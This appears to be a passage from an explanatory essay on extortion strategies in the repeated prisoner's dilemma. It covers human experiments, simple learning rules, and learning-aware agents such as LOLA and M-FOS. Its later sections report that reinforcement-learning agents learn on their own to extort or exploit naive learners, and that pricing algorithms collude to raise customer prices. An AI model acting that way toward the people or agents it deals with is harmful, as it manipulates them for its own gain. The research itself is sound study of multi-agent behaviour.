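People can miss the best reply even when they have nothing to resent. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2024), subjects played against a computer that they knew was using grim trigger. Only 1–2% of them behaved exactly as rational choice theory predicts, and 3–5% did so at least 95% of the time.

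Plain reciprocity may explain most of the gap in the 2014 experiment. Across the four programs, people cooperated 81% of the time after the partner cooperated and 22% of the time after it defected. If everyone followed that rule against every program in a long game, they would cooperate about 37% of the time with the extortioners and 63% with the generous programs, only because the extortioners cooperate less. That difference is roughly three quarters of the gap Hilbe and colleagues observed. This reciprocity still costs the person money and punishes the extortioner, but it doesn't require anyone to notice that the overall split is unfair.

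*The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation* (de Melo and Terada, 2020) reports a similar result from an online experiment. Its 321 participants played 20 rounds against one of the two strong programs, believing that their partner was a person. Each payoff was 2 points higher than usual. The generous program received far more cooperation than the extortionate one. The effect was large, with strategy accounting for 22.5% of the otherwise unexplained variation (partial η² = 0.225).

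People's expectations of what the partner would do next accounted for most of this effect, and their joy accounted for a smaller part. The partners also had animated faces. Friendly expressions increased cooperation with the generous program but had no detectable effect on cooperation with the extortioner.

### Longer games and a known computer

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, reran the two strong programs in China with 256 students. They varied the length of the game and whether the students knew that they faced a computer, with 32 students in each of eight groups:

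| Rounds | Students knew it was a computer | Program with the higher score | Cooperation with the extortioner over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | Generous | No clear trend |
| 60 | Yes | No significant difference | No clear trend |
| 500 | No | Generous, by more | Fell |
| 500 | Yes | Extortionate | Rose |

In the long games where students knew they were playing a computer, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points and the generous program 2.26. The extortioner scored more than 3 points, the payoff for steady mutual cooperation, in half of its games, and it averaged 3.13 over the last 60 rounds. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2015, preprint) reports that the students averaged 1.70 against the extortioner and 2.75 against the generous program.

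These students cooperated with the extortioner in 56% of the first 100 rounds and 76% of the last 100. They cooperated 61% of the time even right after it had defected.

Wang and colleagues reproduced the 2014 result when they used 60 rounds and an unidentified partner, so the country or the students can't explain the opposite results. A lack of practice isn't enough to explain the 2014 result, because students who didn't know that they faced a computer became less cooperative with the extortioner when given 500 rounds. Their behavior fits refusal, or reciprocity, much better than it fits ignorance as the main obstacle to cooperation.

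People who know they are playing a computer have less reason to resist, because no other person is profiting unfairly and resisting won't improve a fixed program's terms. The experiment can't separate these two reasons, because the students in the informed groups learned both facts together. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would also give in to a human who was using a fixed strategy.

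Practice also mattered once people had less reason to resist. In the 60-round games, where students knew they were playing a computer, extortion did only as well as generosity, and students still cooperated more with the generous program.

Extortion also won partly because the generous program did worse than in 2014. Students cooperated with it in only 65% of rounds, though individuals varied widely. The program scores poorly when people exploit it. A person who always defects against it still averages 2.23 points, while the program averages 0.69.

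In more recent work, people do seem to treat machines differently. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) studied 234 participants in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with most participants paired with the AI chatbot GPT-5.2. When partners could chat before every round, participants tended to reciprocate with a human but to cooperate unconditionally with the AI. They also carried out only about half of their threats to punish. But the chatbot rarely defected first, so participants seldom had anything to refuse.

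### A bonus for finishing ahead

A fixed program keeps extorting however often its partner defects, so none of these experiments could show whether refusal changes an extortioner's behaviour. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, paired 102 students with each other for 49 rounds. In some games, a player could win €10 by earning at least 10% more than the partner:

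| Who could win the bonus | Pairs | Cooperation | Rounds of mutual defection | Points per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15 | 55% | 24% | 2.31 |
| One player, known to both | 18 | 35% | 46% | 1.89 |
| Whichever player finished far enough ahead | 18 | 35% | 45% | 1.90 |

When only one player was eligible, ten of the 18 eligible players finished at least 10% ahead. Only two of their partners did so.

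Becks and Milinski identified 19 likely extortioners in the games with a bonus. Their partners resisted, and without the bonus the extortioners would have earned less than the generous players in the ordinary games. But they didn't offer their partners better terms. When only one player was eligible for the bonus, nearly all the extortioners became less likely to return cooperation in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30.

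This is unsurprising given the size of the bonus. Spread over 49 rounds, €10 is worth about 2 points a round, which is more than the average player earned from the games themselves. An extortioner with χ = 3 is 10% ahead as soon as her partner averages about 1.05 points a round. To deny her the bonus, the partner would have had to defect almost all the time and earn only about 1 point a round.

Becks and Milinski picked out extortioners partly by whether they had finished 10% ahead, which weakens the evidence because anyone who tried extortion and failed is missing from the 19. They also acknowledge that the play wasn't extortion in Press and Dyson's strict sense.

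Extortion did make players unpopular with their partners. Afterwards, everyone rated how much they would like to play with the same partner again, from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). Partners gave the generous players an average of 2.0 and the extortioners in the one-sided bonus games 5.1. If people could choose their partners, extortioners might get fewer games.

### When refusing costs too much

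In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) let only one side choose partners. The 167 students played in 46 groups. In each group, a "double player" played 60 rounds with each of two partners at the same time. In 29 groups, a third partner waited, earning nothing, and every ten rounds the double player could swap that person in.

Hilbe and colleagues counted a double player as an extortioner if she cooperated at least 10% less than her partners and her more cooperative partner earned more than her less cooperative one. Thirteen of the 29 double players who could replace a partner met both conditions, compared with one of the 17 who could not.

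The 13 extortioners scored higher than the other double players in groups with replacement, averaging 2.71 points per game and round compared with 2.21. Their partners averaged 1.61, while the other double players' partners also averaged 2.21. The extortioners still fell short of the 3 points of full mutual cooperation, and 16 of the 29 double players didn't extort their partners.

When the double player can replace a partner, refusal mainly hurts the partner who refuses. A partner who defects throughout can otherwise hold the double player to 1 point a round in the game, but a double player with this power can carry on with someone else while the refuser gets nothing for at least ten rounds. Partners who had cooperated half the time or less had a 51% chance of being replaced, compared with 17% for the rest. In questionnaires, many of the replaced players seemed to regret how they had played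 early on.

Refusal can also do too much harm to the person refusing, because everyone loses when cooperation fails. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 630 students in a game modelled on climate negotiations. Each player had €40 and could pay part of it into a common fund over ten rounds. If the group paid in less than an average of €20 each, everyone had a 90% chance of losing whatever they had kept.

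A player who has already paid €20 can expect to keep only €2 if the group fails, so paying a few euros more to cover for a selfish member is clearly better. Fair players made up the shortfall in 40% of the groups' first games and 67% of their third. In the third game, they did so in 13 of 15 groups of six, but in only 7 of 15 groups of 18. Some groups of 18 acted through elected representatives, and after the first game, voters tended to keep the representatives who had paid less.

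Milinski and colleagues suggest that people tolerated selfish players because resisting them put everything at risk in this game, whereas a player who resists in the prisoner's dilemma loses little. They call the selfish players extortioners because they consistently paid less and others often covered for them. Ordinary free riding would look much the same, so this is better evidence about how people respond when refusing is risky than about how they respond to extortion.

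### When extortion is part of an equilibrium

In the prisoner's dilemma, if Bob always cooperated, Alice would be tempted to stop extorting him and always defect. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, looked for a setting where extortion could be part of an equilibrium. They found one in a trust game, which they tested with 112 subjects.

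A truster and a trustee choose at the same time whether to cooperate, and each gets 4 points if both do. If the truster cooperates, the trustee gets more by defecting. The truster does best by cooperating as long as the trustee cooperates more than a quarter of the time. The trustee can therefore extort the truster by cooperating just often enough that cooperating is still the truster's best choice, which earns the trustee more than 4 points on average.

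Accepting extortion can be an equilibrium if trusters see how often the trustee has cooperated, because they can then defect on any trustee who cooperates less often than some minimum. If they see only the trustee's last move, accepting extortion means cooperating even after a defection, so the trustee has no reason to cooperate at all.

Subjects met a new partner in each of at least 20 rounds. When trusters saw the overall frequency, 10 of 29 trustees (34%) averaged more than 4 points. In a second part, where subjects chose a strategy in advance for a computer to play, 17 of 29 (59%) did. When trusters saw only the last move, none of the 27 trustees averaged more than 4 points in either part, although 63% tried an extortionate frequency in the first part and 48% in the second.

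Trusters who saw the frequency were very tolerant. None of those whose play followed a clear minimum insisted on full cooperation, and the most common minimum was one half. In the first part, 28% accepted even a frequency of one quarter, at which cooperating earns them no more than mutual defection, and 17% did in the second part. D'Arcangelo and colleagues note that the share of people willing to accept the worst offers in ultimatum games rarely exceeds 10%.

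Their subjects had less reason to refuse than Bob does, because a truster who punished a trustee wouldn't meet that person in the next round. Any improvement in the trustee's behaviour would mostly benefit others.

### Making extortion unprofitable and making extortioners stop

Milinski (2021) reviews several of these experiments in *Extortion* and concludes that refusal can discipline extortioners in symmetric games, but that extortion wins when one player can earn a bonus for being more competitive or can replace uncooperative partners.

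The conclusion about symmetric games combines two claims, that refusal can make extortion unprofitable and that it can make an extortioner stop. The 2014 experiment shows the first, so someone choosing a program in advance would do better with a generous one. It can't show the second, because its extortioners were fixed programs. Refusal can make an extortioner stop only if she can change her terms and loses by keeping them. The bonus and the power to replace partners both make that loss less likely.

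The ordinary games in Becks and Milinski's experiment met both conditions. Nine players in those games looked generous, and none clearly looked extortionate. The nine are poor evidence that refusal had reformed anyone, because Becks and Milinski selected them partly for cooperating in the first round, which an extortioner doesn't do.

Milinski also estimates that about 40% of people are potential extortioners. But the share in the same experiment was either 1 in 17 or 13 in 29, depending on whether the double player could replace a partner, so any single figure reflects the situation more than it reflects people in general.

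The clearest sign that expected retaliation restrains people comes from the trust game. After at least 20 rounds of experience, subjects chose their strategies in advance. Among trustees, 48% chose to cooperate every time when trusters could see only the trustee's last move, compared with 24% when trusters could see how often the trustee had cooperated overall. Most trusters who saw only the last move played tit for tat, so they punished each defection immediately and didn't have to judge whether the overall split was fair.

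## Adaptation: how simple learners fare against extortion

People often refuse an unfair split because it is unfair. A program that adjusts its play only to score more points doesn't refuse on those grounds, so it is a cleaner test of premise 4, that learning agents end up with nice, forgiving strategies. How well such a program does depends heavily on whether its partner is also learning.

### The naive learner

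A strategy determines how a player reacts within a game, and a learning rule changes the strategy. A tit-for-tat player reacts to every move but doesn't learn, because it follows the same rule in round 1,000 as in round 2.

Let q₁ to q₄ be Bob's four probabilities of cooperating, and let s(p, q) be his average payoff when Alice's strategy is p and his own is q. A naive learner adjusts each probability by

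new qᵢ = qᵢ + η × ∂s(p, q)/∂qᵢ,

and stops at 0 or 1. The derivative is the rate at which Bob's payoff would change if he raised qᵢ slightly and nothing else changed, and η (eta) sets the size of the step. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, use a continuous-time version of this rule. McAvoy and colleagues, in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, use a trial-and-error version, in which the learner compares its strategy with a slightly altered one and switches only if the altered one would score more.

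In both versions, Bob cares only about his own payoff and treats Alice's strategy as fixed. Agents that anticipate their partner's learning don't assume the partner's strategy is fixed. In both versions, Bob can also calculate exactly what an untried strategy would earn, while a real learner has to estimate it from noisy results.

### Climbing towards full cooperation

Suppose Alice again extorts with χ = 3 and Bob always defects at first, so they get 1 point each. Bob then starts to cooperate occasionally after mutual defection.

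He loses 1 point in the round of each attempt. Alice then cooperates with probability 7/26, and once she does, she continues with probability 1/2 each round while he defects. On average, he gets 5 points instead of 1 for 7/13 of a round, a gain of 2.15 points. His net gain is 1.15 points, so the derivative is positive and he starts to cooperate more. Alice gains 3.46 points from each attempt, three times as much as he does.

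The same holds further up the slope. Hilbe and colleagues, in their 2013 work on adaptive dynamics, describe any strategy that enforces a straight-line relation by two numbers. One is the baseline payoff L, which two players using the strategy would get from each other. The other is the slope k, the change in the partner's payoff for each point the player gains. Alice's baseline is 1 and her slope is 1/3. If Bob also uses such a strategy, the two relations together give

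Bob's gain over mutual defection = (L − 1)(1 − k)/(χ − k),

where L and k are his own numbers. Raising L always helps him, and once L is above 1, so does lowering k. With L = 2 and k = 1/2 he gains 0.2 points a round against χ = 3. Raising L to 3 doubles that to 0.4, and lowering k to −2/3, which makes him an unconditional cooperator, brings it to 0.91.

Hilbe and colleagues apply this to a large population whose members all have nearly the same baseline and slope, and which changes in whatever direction most increases a mutant's payoff. When everyone has the same baseline, changing the slope doesn't affect payoffs, so the slope stays constant. The baseline rises if the slope is positive and falls if it is negative. Extortioners have a positive slope, so a large population of them moves towards full cooperation, while steady defectors have a negative slope and keep defecting.

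A climb could still get stuck partway if some strategy beat all its near neighbours without being the best reply. Press and Dyson found no such trap numerically, and Chen and Zinger later proved there is none in games without discounting. *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2021) extended the proof to games with discounting, in which later rounds count for less.

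An adapting path is a series of strategies in which each earns Bob more than the one before, and it ends only when he can't improve any further. If Alice is a fixed extortioner, every such path leads Bob to cooperate in the first round, after mutual cooperation, and after Alice exploits him. Since he then never defects, his two probabilities of cooperating after his own defection no longer matter.

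The proof uses the fact that Alice has tied the two payoffs together, so whatever raises hers raises his. Miyagawa and colleagues show that raising any of Bob's four probabilities never lowers his payoff. Cooperating on the first move, however, can lower it while his later responses are still poor. Once the four probabilities have stopped rising, cooperating on the first move raises his payoff too.

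Two conditions apply. The continuation probability δ must be high enough for strategies like Alice's to exist. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that means δ must be above 1/2. The payoffs must also satisfy 2P < T + S < 2R. These payoffs do, since 2 < 5 < 6, but a game where S, the payoff for being exploited, is very low can fail the first inequality.

The theorem covers where Bob ends up but not how long he takes to get there. Against a very greedy extortioner, he gains so little by cooperating that he could take a long time to settle if his estimates are noisy.

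### Why two naive learners usually end up defecting

All this depends on Alice keeping her strategy fixed. If she were a naive learner too, Bob's full cooperation would lead her to drift towards always defecting, and he would no longer have a reason to cooperate.

McAvoy and colleagues simulated pairs of naive learners in a donation game where cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2. Both players started with random memory-one strategies, and a run ended when neither had accepted a change in 10,000 attempts. Of 100,000 runs, only about 6% ended in mutual cooperation, and the great majority in mutual defection.

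A simplified case shows why. Suppose Alice reacts only to Bob's last move. If Bob cooperates, he loses 1 point now but raises her chance of cooperating in the next round by d, which is worth 2d points to him. He gains overall only if d is above 1/2. If her chances of cooperating after he cooperates and after he defects are random numbers between 0 and 1, d is that large one time in eight, so Bob usually learns to defect. Alice is in the same position, and as each player shifts towards defection, the other has less to gain from cooperating.

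The threshold is the cost of cooperating divided by its benefit, so a larger benefit makes a good outcome more likely. But pairs that started from always defect kept defecting at every ratio McAvoy and colleagues tried.

Populations can escape from defection by neutral drift, but the naive learner in these simulations can't, because it accepts a new strategy only if the payoff is strictly higher. If Alice always defects, Bob gains nothing by becoming willing to return cooperation, since she never cooperates. Small steps also make escape harder. Hilbe and colleagues found that populations restricted to nearby mutants could stay at low payoffs for a long time, even when a more distant strategy would have done better immediately.

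So the naive learner does poorly with both kinds of partner. It cooperates with one who takes most of the gains, and it usually fails to cooperate with another naive learner.

### When Q-learners cooperate

Some equally simple learners do better in pairs. Q-learning is a standard method of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions. The agent keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, usually picks the action with the highest value, and updates that value after every round:

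new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the payoff just received, s′ is the new situation, α is the step size, and γ determines how much later rounds count, as the continuation probability does. If the learner remembers only the last round, the situations are the four outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD.

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied self-play, where both players are copies of one agent and share one Q-table. They proved that the pair can start out always defecting and learn win-stay lose-shift. This can happen, for example, with the temptation payoff lowered from 5 to 4, γ = 0.6, and the following starting values. After mutual defection, defecting is valued at 5 and cooperating at 4. After mutual cooperation, defecting is valued at 6.5 and cooperating at 6.

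1. Both players defect and get 1 point a round. The value of defecting after DD falls from 5 towards 2.5, which is what steady defection is really worth. When it drops below 4, both players try cooperating.
2. They now cooperate after DD but still defect after CC, so they alternate between 3 points and 1. The value of defecting after CC falls from 6.5 towards about 4.4. When it drops below 6, they cooperate after CC as well.
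3. They cooperate in every round, and the value of doing so rises from 6 towards 7.5. Nothing pushes them away from it.

The table's starting values must overrate cooperation compared with what defection delivers, or the players never try it. Starting values are harder to set in neural networks, so Bertrand and colleagues first trained the agent against a random player for 500 steps. The agent then moved from always defect to win-stay lose-shift after about 6,000 steps of self-play.

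Self-play also makes the problem easier. Two copies of a learner that share one table and start from mutual defection make the same move every round unless one explores by randomly picking the lower-valued action. Without exploration, neither collects the temptation payoff or gets exploited, so they don't face the central conflict of the prisoner's dilemma. Bertrand and colleagues prove that cooperation is still very likely with a little exploration and a small step size, but no run reached cooperation when agents explored 20% of the time.

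The payoffs also impose a limit, because win-stay lose-shift is a stable outcome of this process only if γ > (T − R)/(R − P). With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, γ would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so the theorem doesn't cover the standard game. For the same reason, a steady defector does as well as a cooperator against win-stay lose-shift at those payoffs. The only other stable outcomes are always defect and grim trigger, so tit for tat is not stable.

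A fully cooperative equilibrium also requires memory, because Q-learners that can't see the previous round can't make their cooperation depend on their partner's. Agents with separate tables are harder to analyse. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations by Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn in which such agents kept switching strategies but played win-stay lose-shift most of the time.

When companies set prices by algorithm, this kind of cooperation is collusion, and customers pay more. Bertrand and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which pricing software raised profit margins only when several competitors used it.

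### Profiting from a no-regret learner

Learning theorists judge a learner by its regret, which is how much more it could have earned by repeating the best single action in every round, given the moves its opponent made. A no-regret learner's average regret shrinks to zero as the game goes on. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) showed in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that an opponent who knows about the learning can still profit from it.

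The benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the payoff a strategist could get by publicly committing to a (possibly random) way of playing and having the other side play its best response. Against any no-regret learner, a strategist can get an average payoff as close to this value as they like. The Stackelberg value is never less than the strategist would get in a Nash equilibrium of the single round, and it is often more.

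Many popular no-regret learners give away more still, because they nearly always choose the action with the best total so far. In this version of Deng and colleagues' example, the strategist's payoff comes first:

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategist plays Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Strategist plays Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

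The Stackelberg value is 0. Suppose the strategist plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. In the first half, the learner plays Left, which has the highest total, and the strategist gets 0 a round. After the switch, Left's total soon falls below zero. Middle would now earn the learner 1 point a round, but its total is still far below zero from the first half. The learner therefore plays Right, and the strategist gets 2 points a round, for an average of nearly 1 over the whole game.

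The learner ends with almost no regret, since no single action would have done better over all 1,000 rounds. A stricter standard, no swap regret, also requires that the learner could not have done much better by replacing one action with another wherever it used it. Such a learner would catch the mistake of playing Right instead of Middle, and Deng and colleagues prove that no strategist can get more than the Stackelberg value from it. The same limit holds when the learner has only two actions. Deng and colleagues left open how to compute the best plan against learners that follow past totals, and *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) later addressed how hard such problems are.

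The prisoner's dilemma falls outside the theorem, which assumes that the learner has no action that its other actions always match or beat. With Alice's moves held fixed, defecting always earns the learner at least 1 point more than cooperating. A no-regret learner that compares single moves must therefore stop cooperating almost entirely, even against an extortioner, because its measure of regret ignores how its current move affects her later ones. Both players then get about 1 point a round, and the learner avoids extortion only because it doesn't account for the fact that cooperating would earn it more.

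Extortion therefore needs a learner sophisticated enough to compare whole strategies, but not enough to ask why Alice chose hers.

### A learning rule that weighs fairness

McAvoy and colleagues asked whether a different learning rule would do better than naive learning. Like naive learners, learners using their alternative, "fairness-mediated team learning", compare their current strategy with a slightly altered one. They sometimes accept the change if it raises the two players' joint payoff, and sometimes if it narrows the gap between the players' payoffs. The larger the gap, the more often they use the second test.

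One learner of this kind is enough to change the outcome. In the same donation game, most pairs of one fair learner and one naive learner ended up cooperating, even if both began by always defecting:

1. At mutual defection the payoffs are equal, so the fair learner looks for a higher joint payoff and starts to cooperate now and then, at its own expense.
2. This opens a gap in payoffs, so the fair learner begins to favour changes that close it, such as cooperating only when its partner does.
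3. Its partner now earns more by cooperating, and a naive learner follows the higher payoff.

The tests for equality and joint payoff are both necessary. A learner that used only the test for equality tended to end up with equal but low payoffs, and one that used only the test for joint payoff became an unconditional cooperator, which the naive learner exploited. A learner that combined fairness with its own payoff did about as badly as two naive learners.

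McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules compete, with successful rules becoming more common. The outcome depended on how many chances players had to revise their strategies before comparing results. With fewer than about 20 chances, naive learning won, although everyone would have done better if all had used the fair rule, so the choice of rule was itself a prisoner's dilemma. With about 60 or more, the fair rule took over even if only one player in a thousand used it at first. A player using the fair rule loses early on, but those losses lead to later cooperation with either kind of partner, whereas naive learners mostly defect against each other.

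Fairness spreads here because it leads to efficiency. In some other games, two naive learners already reach the highest joint payoff but split it unevenly, and the fair rule could not displace them in those games. Also, only two rules competed, and a third designed to exploit the fair learner's tendency to go first might have changed the result.

To compare the two rules with human behaviour, McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed the 2014 experiment in which students unknowingly played against extortionate and generous programs. A naive learner should come to cooperate fully with both kinds of program, but a fair learner should cooperate fully only with the generous kind, because cooperating with an extortioner widens the gap between their payoffs. With the strongly extortionate and strongly generous programs, students cooperated 31.3% of the time in the first three rounds. In the last three,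 they cooperated 85.4% of the time with the generous program and 33.3% with the extortionate one.

This is good evidence that people are not naive learners, but weaker evidence for this alternative, because plain reciprocity would also produce more cooperation with the generous program. The simulated naive learner also uses the exact payoff of each possible change, while the students had 60 rounds to learn those payoffs.

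### Strategies that make extortion backfire

Chen and Fu reverse the roles of a fixed Alice and an adapting Bob by fixing Bob's strategy and letting Alice choose her extortion factor, χ. They call Bob's strategy "unbending" if Alice's payoff falls whenever she raises χ. Against such a strategy, Alice gets the most points by lowering χ to 1, which gives an even split.

Generous strategies have this property. Suppose Bob's strategy makes his loss relative to mutual cooperation twice Alice's:

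(3 − Bob's payoff) = 2 × (3 − Alice's payoff).

Alice's strategy enforces (Alice's payoff − 1) = χ × (Bob's payoff − 1). Only one pair of payoffs satisfies both, and it gives

Alice's payoff = (4χ − 1)/(2χ − 1).

| Alice's χ | Alice and Bob, if Bob always cooperates | Alice and Bob, if Bob is generous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| 2 | 3.50 and 2.25 | 2.33 and 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73 and 1.91 | 2.20 and 1.40 |
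| 10 | 4.13 and 1.31 | 2.05 and 1.11 |

Alice outscores Bob whenever χ is above 1, whichever strategy he uses. But a higher χ earns her more against an unconditional cooperator and less against the generous Bob. She can get 3 points from him only if she stops extorting.

The unbending strategies include every zero-determinant strategy with χ above 1 and a baseline payoff above the payoff for mutual defection, as well as PSO Gambler, a memory-one strategy that researchers tuned by computer. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation, about half the time after being exploited, never after exploiting the partner, and 12% of the time after mutual defection. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) put PSO Gambler players among extortioners and unconditional cooperators in structured populations. The PSO Gambler players' long-run share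 stayed almost constant as the extortioners became greedier, which helped cooperation survive.

Win-stay lose-shift is unbending only when T + S < 2P, meaning that the two players together earn less when one exploits the other than when both defect. In these games, an extortioner even earns less than its win-stay lose-shift opponent.

In a donation game with a benefit of 4 and a cost of 1, Chen and Fu also let Alice move beyond extortionate strategies and freely adjust how she responded to Bob's last move. When Bob played a fixed generous strategy, she always learned to cooperate fully. Against some other fixed strategies, the outcome depended on her starting strategy, and she could end up always defecting.

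If Alice stays at χ = 3, Bob gets 1.40 points a round by sticking to a generous strategy and 1.91 by giving in, so a naive Bob would give in before he had taught her anything. An unbending strategy is in effect a refusal fixed in advance, and it works only if Alice is the one who adapts. When Alice's strategy is fixed and Bob learns, she ends up with 3.73 and he gets 1.91, whereas both get 3 when a generous Bob is fixed and Alice learns.

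If both players adapt, their relative learning speeds matter. Chen and Fu report that an unbending player can enforce fairness even while learning quickly, provided the strategy stays partly unbending. In their model for strategies like PSO Gambler, however, Bob was partly committed from the start, because two of his four cooperation probabilities never changed. He always cooperated after mutual cooperation and never after exploiting Alice.

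## Learning awareness: agents that shape how their partners learn

A naive learner assumes its partner's strategy is fixed, which is wrong whenever the partner is also learning. A learning-aware agent accounts for how its own play changes what its partner learns. If Alice knows that Bob shifts towards actions that have been rewarded, she can choose her own actions to steer him. Researchers call this opponent shaping.

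Premise 4, that learning agents end up with nice, forgiving strategies, is more likely to hold for learning-aware agents than for naive learners, since two naive learners usually end up defecting. Learning-aware agents often cooperate with each other. But they also discover extortion without being shown it, and according to the leading explanation of their cooperation, they extort before they cooperate.

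Most of the experiments use a donation game in which a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the partner 2. Each player therefore gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −1 and the defector gets 2. The two earliest papers subtract 2 from all these payoffs, and adding it back puts the results on the same scale.

### LOLA: looking one step ahead

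Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first well-known method, LOLA. Let a(p, q) be Alice's average payoff and s(p, q) Bob's, where p and q are their strategies. A naive Alice tries to raise a(p, q). With LOLA, she instead tries to raise a(p, q + Δq), her payoff after Bob has taken one naive learning step, where Δqⱼ = η × ∂s/∂qⱼ. For small steps, her rule becomes

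new pᵢ = pᵢ + α × [∂a/∂pᵢ + η × Σⱼ (∂a/∂qⱼ) × (∂²s/∂pᵢ∂qⱼ)].

Here α and η are Alice's and Bob's step sizes. The first term in the brackets is the naive learner's rule. For each of Bob's probabilities qⱼ, the second term multiplies how much Alice gains when Bob raises qⱼ by how much a rise in pᵢ increases his incentive to raise it, then adds up the results.

Suppose the game is very long, Alice always defects, and Bob cooperates in 10% of rounds whatever she does. His step size η is 0.1. Cooperating after he cooperates would lose Alice 1 point in a tenth of rounds, so the naive term is −0.1. But each extra round of cooperation from Bob is worth 2 points to her, and having his cooperation returned is worth 2 points to him, so the shaping term is 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4. The total is positive, so she starts to return his cooperation. For cooperating after he defects, both terms are negative (−0.9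 and −0.4), so she continues to punish defection, and her strategy moves from always defect towards tit for tat.

Once Bob cooperates in every round, however, the naive term is −1 and outweighs the shaping term at this step size, so Alice's update pushes her toward defecting against him.

Foerster and colleagues ran each pairing 50 times with a continuation probability of 0.96. When the agents could calculate their payoffs exactly, pairs of LOLA agents played tit for tat 81% of the time and averaged 0.94 points a round, while pairs of naive learners averaged 0.02. When the agents had to estimate the effects of their choices from games they had played, LOLA pairs played tit for tat 66% of the time and averaged 0.83. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned 0.72 and the naive learner earned 0.46, which was still far more than the naive learner would have earned with another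 naive learner.

To use LOLA, Alice must know Bob's current strategy and how he learns. Foerster and colleagues also tested agents that had to infer their partner's strategy from its behaviour. In the test game, two players collect red and blue coins, and each hurts the other by taking coins of the other's colour. LOLA agents that knew each other's strategies took their own colour about 80% of the time, while those that had to infer them did so only about 60% of the time. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour.

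LOLA also assumes that the partner is naive, which is false when both players use LOLA. *LOQA* (2024) describes several attempted repairs, including COLA, which tries to remove this inconsistency, and SOS, which mixes LOLA with a more stable learning rule.

### M-FOS: shaping over many games

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent, M-FOS, that learns over a series of repeated games. In each step it chooses a strategy for one whole repeated prisoner's dilemma, collects the payoff, and sees how its partner's strategy has changed. It learns by trial and error to maximise its total payoff over 100 such steps, so it doesn't need to be told how the partner learns. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, it could see the partner's current strategy.

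Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS in two ways, with a standard reinforcement learning method and with a genetic algorithm, and reported the better result for each pairing:

| Pairing | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner and naive learner | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| LOLA and naive learner | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| LOLA and LOLA | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | 1.49 | −0.14 |
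| M-FOS and LOLA | 1.27 | −0.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The naive learner did worse against M-FOS than it would have done by always defecting. A fixed extortioner can't cause that, because it always leaves its partner a reason to cooperate. M-FOS did this by changing strategy as the learner adapted. It played tit for tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between something like extortion and plain defection. The learner adjusted in small steps, so it was always late in responding to these changes.

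When Lu and colleagues replaced the naive learner with a partner that could see M-FOS's next strategy and play the best reply to it, this trick no longer worked. M-FOS then settled on a strategy close to true zero-determinant extortion and earned 1.29. If the partner cooperated in every round, this payoff corresponds to an extortion factor of about 3.

M-FOS mostly learned tit for tat against copies of itself. It trained only with naive partners at first, and other M-FOS agents gradually replaced them, so the agents that ended up cooperating had first learned to exploit. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, reports that LOLA's tit for tat and M-FOS's extortion both surprised the researchers. It also notes that M-FOS found extortion within about a decade of Press and Dyson's work.

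Mutual shaping can go very badly in Chicken, a game where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. If one went straight and the other swerved, the first gained 1 point and the second lost 1, but if they crashed, each lost 100. A LOLA agent tends to go straight early on to make its partner swerve, which earned it 0.94 points a round against a naive learner. Two LOLA agents, each waiting for the other to learn to swerve, averaged −86 points a round, so they must have crashed in most rounds.

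### How extortion could lead to cooperation

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation for why learning-aware agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. They argued that extortion is the best response to a naive learner, that two extortioners push each other towards cooperation, and that agents face both pressures in a population that mixes naive and learning-aware agents.

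They tested the claim about naive learners with agents that used memory-one strategies and could calculate their payoffs exactly. A learning-aware agent that started by always defecting learned to extort its naive partners. Across 64 runs, the strategies it found were close to Press and Dyson's formula, much closer than random strategies were. But "best response" is a little too strong, because M-FOS earned more by varying its play over time than a fixed extortioner would. The claim is safer for an agent that must keep one memory-one strategy while its partner learns.

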